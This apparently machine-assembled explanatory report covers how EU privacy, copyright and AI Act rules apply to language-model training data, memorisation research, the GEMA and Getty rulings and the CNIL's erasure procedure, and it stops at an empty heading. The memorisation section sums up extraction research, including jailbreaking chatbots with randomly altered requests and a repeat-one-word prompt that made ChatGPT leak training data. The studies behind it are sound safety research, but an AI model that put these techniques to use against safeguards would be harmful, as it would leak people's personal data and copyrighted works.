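# Conflicting legal demands on AI training data, and whether unlearning and provenance can meet them

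## What the law asks of training data, and where that data sits

Training data is the material a developer uses to build an AI model. For a language model it is mostly text copied from the web. Much of that text is about living people or is under copyright, so several bodies of law apply to the same files. Four demands matter most in the European Union (EU), and all four can apply to a single document. A person can ask a developer to erase data about them, a copyright owner can opt a work out of automated copying, some developers must test their data for bias, and nearly all must keep records of what they collected and how they used it.

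### One web page, from the crawl to the copies

Suppose a journalist writes a profile of a nurse for a local newspaper's website. The profile gives her name and mentions that she went back to work after cancer treatment. The facts about her are personal data, which in EU law means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, her cancer falls into a stricter class, the "special categories" of health, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and the like. Organisations may not process such sensitive data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The text is also a copyright work, owned by the journalist or the newspaper depending on their contract. (The byline is personal data too, so the journalist has a privacy claim as well.)

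The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is where the EU's national privacy regulators agree common positions. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, divide collection into four steps. First, the developer chooses which sites to visit and which to leave out. Second, a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, copies those pages into storage. Third, the developer cleans the copies by removing duplicates and leftover page code. Fourth, the developer sorts what remains into a dataset and throws out low-quality text. A crawler without selection criteria adds every link it meets to its list, so a few starting addresses can expand into a large part of the internet, and the developer has little idea whose data it holds. Still, up to this point the profile is ordinary text in a file, and someone can find it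 by searching for the nurse's name and delete it.

Training changes that. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with some input text to give a probability for each possible next word. Training is the process that sets the weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of the profile, say "after her treatment she returned to the", and checks what probability the model gave to the word that really came next, "ward". The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability: about 2.3 if the model gave "ward" a 10% chance, about 0.7 if it gave 50%. The program then works out, for every weight, which direction would have made the loss smaller, and moves the weight a tiny distance that way:

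new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight)

During training, a program adjusts the model's weights slightly for each page in the dataset. If one of those pages is a nurse's profile, the program doesn't file it anywhere. The profile's effect on the weights is mixed with that of millions of other pages, so nobody can find it in the finished model and delete it. Models still retain some passages well enough for users to extract them, which researchers call memorisation. The European Data Protection Board accepts that, with present techniques, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

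Fine-tuning continues the same training procedure from the finished weights. It uses a smaller dataset, such as a recruiter's past job applications, chosen to adapt the model to a particular task.

After training, data from the page can turn up in places unrelated to the original crawl. Developers put output filters around a model to block or alter answers without changing its weights. A filter that blocks answers about the nurse has to contain her name, or something that matches it. So does a suppression list, which records the people, works or sites a developer must not collect again. If a user pastes the profile into a chatbot, the service's logs store a new copy, and Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Models in the dark* that some services reuse these inputs and outputs for further training. The page is less likely to appear in documentation, which normally describes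 whole datasets and their sources and rarely mentions a single page.

Downstream copies of the model are the last place the data may sit. Other companies download the model, fine-tune it, merge it with other models and pass it on, along with whatever the weights retained of the profile. Graßhoff and colleagues call these derivatives "models in the dark", because companies in the chain typically know nothing about anyone more than one step away. If the nurse talks to a customer-service bot three steps down the chain, she has no reason to suspect that it derives from a model trained on her profile.

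Privacy requests go to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A firm that scrapes the web on a developer's detailed instructions is generally only a processor, and the developer is the controller. If the developer obtains a dataset that someone else has already scraped, the EDPB's draft treats each of them as responsible for its own part. The nurse may therefore need to write to several companies about one page.

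### Who can demand what

**Erasure and objection.** Article 17 of the GDPR entitles the nurse to have her data erased without undue delay on any of several grounds, such as that the controller no longer needs the data, that it processed them unlawfully, or that she has objected and it has no overriding reason to continue. Article 21 gives her the right to object, which matters most for scraped data. Private developers can hardly ask millions of strangers for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people concerned. Anyone whose data a controller processes on that basis can object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the controller must stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override theirs. The nurse may not even need to request deletion of the sentence about her cancer,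 because the EDPB's draft expects developers who collect sensitive data by accident to delete it from their datasets as soon as they identify it.

**Copyright opt-outs.** The newspaper needs no request at all. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive contains the text and data mining exception, which allows anyone to copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis. Under Article 4(3) the exception falls away where the rightholder has expressly reserved the work, for online content by machine-readable means. Publishers commonly use robots.txt, a file on a website that lists what crawlers should leave alone. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, then requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and obeying these reservations. (A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market.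 A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products.)

Respecting opt-outs can also help a developer under privacy law. The EDPB gives the example of a developer that uses only content people have manifestly made public, leaves out works whose owners objected to mining, and takes several precautions against memorisation. It thinks this developer's legitimate interest would generally prevail. However, a missing robots.txt file does not count as anyone's consent.

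**Bias testing.** This duty arises when a company sells a high-risk AI system, and no individual has to trigger it. The high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III include those for employment, education and credit assessment. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes the model that learned from the profile and sells it to rank job applicants. Article 10(2)(f) and (g), in the marked-up text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require the firm to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against any it finds. To learn whether the system gives lower rankings to people who have had cancer, the firm has to know which people have had cancer. Article 4a permits that use of sensitive data under strict conditions when no other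 data will do.

**Records.** Several overlapping duties require records, and authorities enforce most of them. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires every controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Article 11 of the AI Act requires technical documentation for a high-risk system before it reaches the market, including where the training data came from, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep that documentation for ten years afterwards. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep lighter documentation and publish a summary of the training content. All these duties concern provenance, a record of where data came from, when and on what terms, and they do not oblige anyone to keep the nurse's profile itself.

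Regulators and courts can also order companies to retain data. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets the European Commission's AI Office order a company to keep "all data and documents" the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power covers the systems that the Office supervises directly, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A court can issue a similar order, called a litigation hold, to preserve possible evidence.

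The two laws have different triggers because they are designed differently. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the AI Act as product safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that directly protects a fundamental right. A product goes on the market once, but people can object at any time during its life.

### The demands set against the places

The table gives each demand as it stands before any exception. A dash means that the demand does not reach that place.

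| Where the data sits | Erasure or objection | Copyright opt-out | Bias testing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | delete | do not use | — | keep (source, date) |
| Cleaned dataset | delete | do not use | use | keep (source, selection method) |
| Weights | delete, if the page is still in them | do not use, if they hold a copy | use (to run the tests) | keep (a description) |
| Output filter | keep (the name it blocks) | keep (the work it blocks) | — | keep (evidence that it works) |
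| User logs | delete | do not use for training | use, if they feed later training | keep (event logs of high-risk systems) |
| Documentation | delete any names | — | keep (reasons for using sensitive data) | keep |
| Downstream copies | delete | do not use | use | keep |

In two rows, the cleaned dataset and the downstream copies, all four demands apply unconditionally. They mostly don't conflict, because the records column requires a description of the data or the model, while the erasure column applies to the page itself. In the filter row, to honour the nurse's request by filtering the model's answers, the developer has to keep her name.

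### Real and apparent conflicts

Two rules are in real conflict when a developer has no way to comply with both. The conflict is only apparent if an exception in one rule resolves it.

Most of the conflicts in the table are only apparent. Article 17(3) of the GDPR lifts the right to erasure to the extent that processing is necessary for a legal obligation under EU or member-state law, or for legal claims, among other purposes. So if the technical documentation of a high-risk system has to mention the profile, the developer deletes the profile and keeps the mention. The exemption covers only necessary processing, so it would not excuse a developer who kept the whole crawl and called it record-keeping. An opt-out rarely conflicts with the duty to test for bias, since the duty does not require any particular newspaper's articles and the firm can test with other data.

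Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended, the Act does not affect the GDPR except through Article 4a and through Article 59, which covers supervised test environments. A provider therefore cannot cite the Act as a general reason to refuse the nurse's request. If a record-keeping duty in the Act overrides her request, it does so because the GDPR itself makes an exception for legal obligations.

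Where neither the GDPR nor the AI Act contains an exception, a conflict between them can't be settled by rank, because both are EU regulations. In discussing the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), the EDPB (2026) has taken the position that laws of equal rank must be interpreted as compatible, and the same reasoning should hold for the AI Act. Real conflicts are more likely between EU law and foreign law. A foreign court's order to preserve data is not an obligation under EU or member-state law, so a developer that receives one has to argue that the GDPR's exception for legal claims allows it to keep the data.

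A developer who cannot remove the profile from the weights faces a technical problem rather than a legal conflict, because no second rule prevents the removal. Machine unlearning tries to solve this problem by making a trained model behave as if it had never seen chosen data.

### What applies now and what has moved

The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were delayed. The AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

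| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Erasure, objection and accountability (GDPR Articles 17, 21 and 5(2)) | 25 May 2018 |
| Copyright opt-outs (Copyright Directive Article 4(3)) | national laws, due by 7 June 2021 |
| Copyright policy, documentation and training summary for general-purpose models (AI Act Article 53) | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market by then, 2 August 2027 |
| Permission to use sensitive data against bias (AI Act Article 4a) | in force now |
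| AI Office power to order retention (AI Act Article 75a) | in force now |
| Bias testing, technical documentation and ten-year retention for Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools (AI Act Articles 10, 11 and 18) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the firm with the applicant-ranking tool may use sensitive data to look for bias, but the AI Act does not yet require it to look. A system that goes on the market before the high-risk rules take effect for its type stays exempt even after that date, until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

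The GDPR may change as well. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification of data protection rules. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the position includes a new article confirming that developers may rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI. Before any of this can become law, the European Parliament must settle its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, and then negotiate a common text with the Council and the Commission.

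## Whether a trained model still contains its training data

Suppose the developer deletes the nurse's profile from its crawl and its cleaned dataset. If the trained model contains none of the profile, the developer has fully met her erasure request, and the newspaper has no copyright claim against the model itself. If the weights do contain it, both claims apply to the model and to every copy that other companies have downloaded. Since 2024, courts and regulators have reached different conclusions about whether models contain their training data, partly because they considered different models and partly because they meant different things by "contain".

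### How researchers measure memorisation

Researchers check whether a model can finish a passage from its training data. They take 100 tokens (words or word fragments) of the text, give the model the first 50 as a prefix, and test it on the next 50, the suffix. In the older version of the test, they ask for the most likely continuation and count the passage as memorised if the continuation matches the suffix exactly. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) used this version in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* and found that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models memorised more, and so did models whose training data repeated the same passage many times.

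Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, work with the probabilities directly. The chance that a model produces the whole suffix is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens, one after another:

p = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prefix, tokens 1 to 49)

The researcher can calculate p without generating any text, by running the passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities it gives to the 50 correct tokens. For p to reach 50%, those probabilities must average about 98.6%. If each were 30%, which would be good for ordinary prose, the model would produce the suffix about once in 10²⁶ attempts. So a high p is very hard to explain as a lucky guess, unless the text is predictable, such as a list of consecutive numbers.

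Someone who asks n times receives the suffix at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, a user who asks a thousand times has a 63% chance of receiving it, but the older test, which made only one attempt, would probably have missed it.

Both versions have limits that matter for the law. Only someone who can see the model's probabilities can compute p, which in practice means the developer, or anyone at all if the developer has published the weights. A low p for one prefix does not prove that no other prompt would work. And the test counts exact wording only. That suits copyright, which protects an author's expression, but it undercounts personal data: a model that tells a stranger in its own words that the nurse had cancer may score close to zero on the journalist's sentence. (Membership inference is a different test, which asks whether an item was in the training data at all.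 A model can have trained on a page without anyone being able to get the page back out.)

### Books, phone numbers and a limit on capacity

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) ran the probabilistic test on whole books, sliding the 100-token window through each one and recording p at every position. Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta published in 2024, could reproduce 42% of the first Harry Potter novel in 50-token stretches with p above one half, compared with about 4% for Meta's first Llama model of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B's figure for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta at the time, was 0.13%. The researchers later got the model to write out nearly the entire Harry Potter novel from the first line of chapter one.

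Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial chatbots in *Extracting books from production language models*. They could not see the probabilities these models assign to words, so they gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the model refused, they tried a jailbreak, sending many randomly altered versions of the request until one got through. They then kept asking for more and measured how much of the book came back in long, nearly verbatim blocks.

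| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | no | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so the 4% figure measures how well its safeguards held and is weak evidence of what its weights contain.

Earlier studies extracted personal data from language models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, checked 1,800 samples that seemed likely to be memorised, and confirmed that 604 were verbatim training data. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, in certain cases from a single training document. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked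 ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced training data instead. For about $200 they collected more than 10,000 memorised passages, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details.

Still, a model cannot store most of its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that holds for Llama 3.1 70B, its capacity is roughly 30 gigabytes. Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, so less than one part in a thousand would fit uncompressed. The model is most likely to retain texts that appear many times on the web. It probably does not retain a profile of a nurse that appeared once in a local paper, but the GPT-2 result means the developer cannot assume so without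 testing.

### Whether the weights are personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority took the clearest position against, concluding in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that a language model stores no personal data. It argues that the model breaks a name into fragments, called tokens, and stores numerical relations between them, and that neither a token nor a relation points to a person in the way that an IP address or customer number can. The authority does not accept a chatbot's output of someone's details as proof that the model had memorised them, and it considers deliberate extraction too laborious to be a realistic means of identification.

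In the view of Hamburg's data protection authority, the nurse can therefore demand erasure or correction of a chatbot's inputs and outputs but has no rights over the model itself. The authority also concludes that unlawful training does not make it unlawful for another company to use the model, though the training itself must still comply with the GDPR.

The argument from fragments seems too broad. It would also imply that zipping a patient list makes it anonymous, because the compressed file contains no readable names. Anonymity depends on whether someone can recover the names with reasonable effort. The Hamburg authority's empirical claim on that point now looks wrong for famous texts, though it may still be right for an obscure person.

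The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024*, issued in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request, makes a model's anonymity depend on whether personal data can be recovered from it. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for everyone in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting their data directly from the model and the likelihood of anyone obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. A model built to give out information about a particular person, such as one fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice, cannot be anonymous.

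The standard applies to each person individually, so a developer cannot meet it by showing that the average risk is low. A regulator looks at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, whether the training method limited memorisation, how well the model resisted known attacks, and whether the developer has documents to prove all this. If the documents do not show that the anonymisation worked, the regulator can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. If the model meets the standard, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, even if the training was unlawful.

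In July 2025 the French authority, the CNIL, published guidance on how to apply the opinion. It expects the GDPR to cover many models trained on personal data. The guidance says developers should first consider whether memorisation is plausible, then attack their own models and record the results. It also covers closed systems built around models that are not anonymous, which the EDPB's test leaves less clear. If users cannot reach the weights, and output filters make extraction insignificantly likely, the use of such a system may fall outside the GDPR, even though the model itself is still covered and the filters remove nothing from its weights.

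Since January 2025, under Assembly Bill 1008, California's consumer privacy law has provided that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. This rules out the Hamburg argument about tokens in California. However, the nurse would gain little, because the same law excludes most information that is lawfully public, including what widely distributed media have published, and its right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer herself.

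### Whether the weights are a copy

Copyright owners have a tactical reason to ask the same question. TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization* explains that if training is lawful, their next best argument is that the trained model is itself an infringing copy, so anyone who distributes it infringes too. The argument is plausible because the EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors broad control over reproduction, "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part".

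The argument that a trained model can still contain its training data succeeded in Munich on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs, among them "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the parties agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, and the case concerned only the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models. As evidence, GEMA asked ChatGPT for the chorus of a song, for example, and compared the answer with the original.

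OpenAI argued that its models learn statistical patterns and do not store texts, that the user who types the prompt is responsible for the answer, and that the text and data mining exception covered any copying. According to CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI*, the court rejected the first argument because the model could reproduce the lyrics recognisably when prompted, even though they existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. A copy that can be perceived only through a device or an interface is still a reproduction. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. It accepted that a user who provokes an infringing answer might take over that responsibility, but GEMA's prompts were too simple to shift it.

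Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the judges divided model development into phases when they applied the text and data mining exception. They held that the exception covers compiling a corpus and converting it into machine-readable text. It does not cover the training that follows, in so far as training reproduces the works in the model, because mining extracts information about texts and these weights contained the texts themselves. The judges thought the directive's wording too clear to allow a more technology-friendly reading. They also rejected the idea that people who put lyrics online implicitly consent to training.

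The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and in its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach or, alternatively, imprisonment. OpenAI must also disclose how far it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and pay damages. GEMA lost only its claim that attributing altered lyrics to the authors violated the authors' personality rights. The order bears on unlearning because it covers the model as well as its outputs. An output filter could stop ChatGPT from reciting "Atemlos", but on its face the order also requires OpenAI to remove the lyrics from the weights, or to stop using those weights where German law applies.

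The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The chamber that issued the judgment has since applied its reasoning to music. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reported on 31 July 2026 that Suno, an American music generator, had lost to GEMA on most points. According to Conventus Law, the judges prohibited, among other things, the reproduction of six compositions "through memorisation in the model".

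Critics object mainly to the word "copy". Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the Munich court treated an accidental by-product of training as infringement and stretched "reproduction" far beyond its purpose. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that lawyers discuss training as one act, though it has at least five stages, beginning with ordinary copies on disks and ending with something quite different. This second objection applies less to the judgment than to the commentary on it, since the court did separate the corpus from the weights.

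The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI* on 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich judgment. Getty, a picture agency, said that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. Its remaining argument was that Stability was dealing in an "infringing copy" under the Copyright Act of 1988 by making the finished model available in the UK.

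Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that a copy must have contained the work at some time, and found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored any of the photographs. Getty had not tried to prove otherwise, arguing instead that a model is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have involved infringement, whatever its weights contain. The court gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025. If Getty's reading prevailed, this kind of claim in Britain would no longer depend on memorisation, because the way a company made its model would be enough to make it an infringing copy.

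### The first case to reach Luxembourg

One case before the Court of Justice of the European Union could have settled the question for the whole EU. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google in Budapest over its chatbot Gemini. Its claim is based on the special right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and it claims no copyright in the articles (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

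On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union without binding them, recommended that the Court declare the two training questions inadmissible. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the questions hypothetical because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had already called the facts of the reference murky and urged caution.

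Szpunar (2026) answers the questions anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. He considers the copying before and during training separately from "the trained model in itself", and concludes that the mining exception generally covers the reproductions that training involves, provided that access was lawful and the rightholder had not opted out. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar takes the lawful access condition to rule out using pirate libraries and circumventing technical barriers. A rightholder who wants to check whether a developer respected an opt-out can start from the training summary that the AI Act requires. Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

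Szpunar's main advice concerns answers that draw on web pages Gemini fetches when a user asks a question. These answers don't involve memorisation but can be mistaken for evidence of it, because a chatbot that recites an article may have just looked it up. Like Company's own example shows how little one can learn from an output. A user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and the answer included the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned. Szpunar thinks the answer probably did not infringe the publisher's right, because that right protects the form of expression, not the facts.

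The Court has not ruled or set a date for its judgment. If it follows Szpunar on admissibility, it will not decide whether weights are a copy. That would undercut one of the Munich regional court's reasons for not referring its own case to Luxembourg, which was that *Like Company* was going to clarify the law. The appeal judges in Munich could still refer their own questions.

### Facts or definitions

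A judge could agree with both the Munich and London judgments, because the evidence differed. The Munich court held that a model contains a song if anyone can get the song from it with a simple request, and the London court held that a model that never stored a photograph is not a copy of it. GEMA chose nine works that the model could reproduce, while Getty did not claim that the weights held its pictures. Image generators do sometimes memorise pictures. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) recovered near-identical copies of about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion by generating 175 million pictures from the captions of heavily duplicated training images. A photographer whose work was among those recovered could have argued in London that the weights held the picture.

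Wyczik, by contrast, accepts that the model can output the lyrics but disagrees with the Munich court that this makes it a copy. Hamburg and the EDPB disagree about both what it means for data to be in a model and how hard the data are to extract. Szpunar and the Munich judges both treat training as involving reproduction, but he thinks the mining exception generally covers it, while they limit the exception to preparing the corpus.

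Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, think the most likely outcome under current American copyright law is a functional view, under which a model contains a work only if extracting it is straightforward. They find this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Under this view, Llama 3.1 70B would be a copy of the first Harry Potter novel but almost certainly not of *Sandman Slim*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which output nearly a whole book but only after a jailbreak, would be a hard case.

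The need for the jailbreak would not exclude the data under the EDPB's test, which counts intentional extraction by any means reasonably likely to be used. The same weights can therefore fall outside the newspaper's copyright and still be personal data about the nurse.

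## Erasure requests against a trained model

Suppose the nurse asks the developer to delete everything it holds about her, including whatever the model retains. On 5 January 2026 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, published *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), which takes developers through such a request from beginning to end. The procedure does not bind courts or the authorities of other countries. It applies to the training data and, unless the model is anonymous under the EDPB's test, to the model as well.

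### Finding her

The CNIL asks developers to tell people whether they took a request to concern the training data or the model, and what they did about it. This matters most when a developer deletes the nurse's profile from its dataset but leaves the existing model unchanged, because she might otherwise believe that her data had been removed from the model too.

Erasing someone's data from the dataset is easier than erasing it from the model. Developers do not have to keep names or web addresses merely so that people can use their rights later. For example, a developer that has blurred the faces in a set of photographs need not keep the originals. But people can supply the missing details, such as a username, a picture or the address of a page. If a crawl is too big to search by keyword, the CNIL suggests that the developer index the addresses it scraped, as the public web archive Common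 Crawl does, and ask people which pages concern them. The nurse knows the address of her profile, so the search should be quick. The developer may demand proof of identity only if it reasonably doubts that the data are hers.

Personal data is harder to find in the model than in the dataset. The CNIL doubts that any developer can currently find everything a large model has memorised about one person. But developers can sometimes establish that a model learned something about the person, and the CNIL recommends preparing a set of prompts to check, such as requests to complete a biography or an article. If the nurse's profile is still in the dataset, its opening can serve as the prompt, so the developer should test the model before deleting the profile. Otherwise, it has to ask her for a copy.

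The CNIL also accepts that a developer may ask the person for the prompts that she thinks reveal memorisation. This seems the weakest part of the procedure, because the nurse can only type questions into a chatbot, possibly one with an output filter, while the developer can see the model's probabilities. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that people do not have to show that a model contains their data before they make a request, and that testing from the outside can lead to the false conclusion that it does not. Such testing can also wrongly suggest that the model does contain the data, if the chatbot invented the answer or looked it up. If the answer came from documents that another company connected to the chatbot, the nurse has to write to that company.

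If the test finds a person's data in the model's output, the developer must confirm this to them and, if they ask for a copy of their data, should show them examples of the output. If the test finds nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the CNIL recommends telling them that the model may have retained their data. A developer that still has the training data should also confirm that it trained on theirs. Often the developer will be unable to say anything more definite to someone who appeared once in a local newspaper.

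### What the developer may weigh

If the model reproduces something about the nurse, the CNIL does not automatically require the developer to remove it. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm disclosure would do to her against the developer's freedom to conduct a business, taking into account how feasible a remedy is and how much money, staff time, computing and environmental damage it would involve. Harm includes the effects of false statements, such as when a chatbot wrongly attributes a crime to someone or reports a living person dead.

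The CNIL gives two examples. In the first, a language model trained on many public sources correctly tells users what offices certain public figures hold, and one of them asks for erasure. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In the second, a developer trained a model for insurance companies on real claims and could not make it anonymous without spoiling its performance. A claimant discovers that some questions make the model reveal the financial settlement of his claim. Here the developer must in principle propose a solution, even though the claimant never objected to being in the training data.

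The examples differ in nearly every respect, so they do not show which factor decides the outcome. The politician's information is public and harmless, and the model is expensive to retrain. The claimant's information is private, he has proof that the model reveals it, and a specialised model is presumably cheaper to retrain. The politician might also lose regardless of cost, because freedom of expression and information is an exception to the right to erasure. The nurse's case falls in between, because her data is sensitive but the model is expensive to retrain. Under the CNIL's criteria, the developer probably could not refuse her any remedy, but it could probably offer her a filter instead of retraining.

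### Retrain, filter or refuse

The developer must answer as soon as possible, and within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has many requests to deal with, provided it tells the requester. If a request arrives on 6 December 2026, the answer is due by 6 January 2027, or by 6 March with the extension.

The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy because it removes the data from the model itself, but retraining is possible only if the developer still has the rest of the training data. Since retraining a large model for every request is impractical, the CNIL allows developers to retrain periodically and handle many requests at once. A €20 million training run seems absurd for one request, but spread over 10,000 requests it costs €2,000 each. A developer that is going to train a successor anyway only has to leave the requester's data out. Cost is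 therefore a much stronger reason for leaving the data in the current model than for including them in the next one.

The CNIL recommends output filters when the next training run is too far off or retraining would be disproportionate. It accepts them only if the developer shows that they are effective and that users cannot get around them. That standard is demanding, given that Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted books from two commercial chatbots by jailbreaking them. Graßhoff and colleagues doubt that filters can be much more than an emergency measure. Because filters are part of the system around the model, a developer that supplies the model to other companies also has to give them the means to filter. Anyone who runs published weights on their own computer can leave the filter out.

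The CNIL prefers general rules to lists of names. Under a general rule, software looks for personal details in every answer and replaces them with placeholders, unless the product is meant to produce such details. The developer then doesn't need to keep the nurse's name in order to block it, which avoids the conflict between erasing her data and filtering them. However, the rule will also catch harmless answers. A developer that falls back on a list must keep it secure and check that its use does not reveal who is on it. If a chatbot will discuss every nurse at the hospital except one, an attacker can guess that she objected, and probably that she was in the training data.

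A developer that refuses an erasure request must explain why, and must have warned people in advance that their rights were limited. The CNIL says that if techniques for finding and removing data improve, developers will have to grant some requests they can refuse today.

### Whether she can insist on retraining

Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023) think a data subject can demand full retraining. In *Algorithms that forget*, as quoted by Graßhoff and colleagues, they argue that full retraining is the only unlearning method with a theoretically proven guarantee, so a request for it has a legal basis in Article 17 of the GDPR, and full compliance means granting it. In the CNIL's first example, however, the request fails because of the expense of retraining.

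The wording of the GDPR favours Juliussen and his co-authors. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report on how organisations handle these requests, lists the five exceptions to the right: freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Expense is not an exception, although the drafters mentioned cost in Article 17(2), which covers telling others about an erasure, and so could have mentioned it for the erasure itself.

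The CNIL has a different argument for considering cost. It reasons that the right to erasure mostly follows from the right to object, which already involves a balance of interests. This works well for someone who objects to lawful processing, but less well for someone who says the processing was unlawful from the start, because unlawful processing is a separate ground for erasure and Article 17 sets no balancing test for it.

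The nurse can make that second argument about the sentence on her cancer, since it is sensitive data. Her chances may depend on *GC and Others* (2019), in which the Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing such data applies to a search engine operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping cautiously extend this reasoning to developers who collect sensitive data unintentionally, provided that their processing resembles a search engine's, they cannot reliably tell what they have collected, and they take measures to stop the data from spreading.

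Those measures include deleting the data from the datasets, testing whether attackers can extract sensitive data from the model, and filtering and monitoring its outputs. The EDPB wants developers to consider unlearning "in the longer term", and describes it as a possible alternative to filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion. So a developer that meets the conditions would not have to retrain for the nurse now. A developer that scraped health forums on purpose could not use this argument, and could defend a refusal only on cost. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) welcomes the EDPB's admission that models cannot easily unlearn, but criticises the requirements for not always taking account of it.

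A developer might also refuse by arguing that removing the data would damage the model. Graßhoff and colleagues report that performance can deteriorate sharply as unlearning removes more data, and consider it unclear how far that excuses a refusal. Developers of high-risk systems can also point to Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

### The developer that cannot identify her

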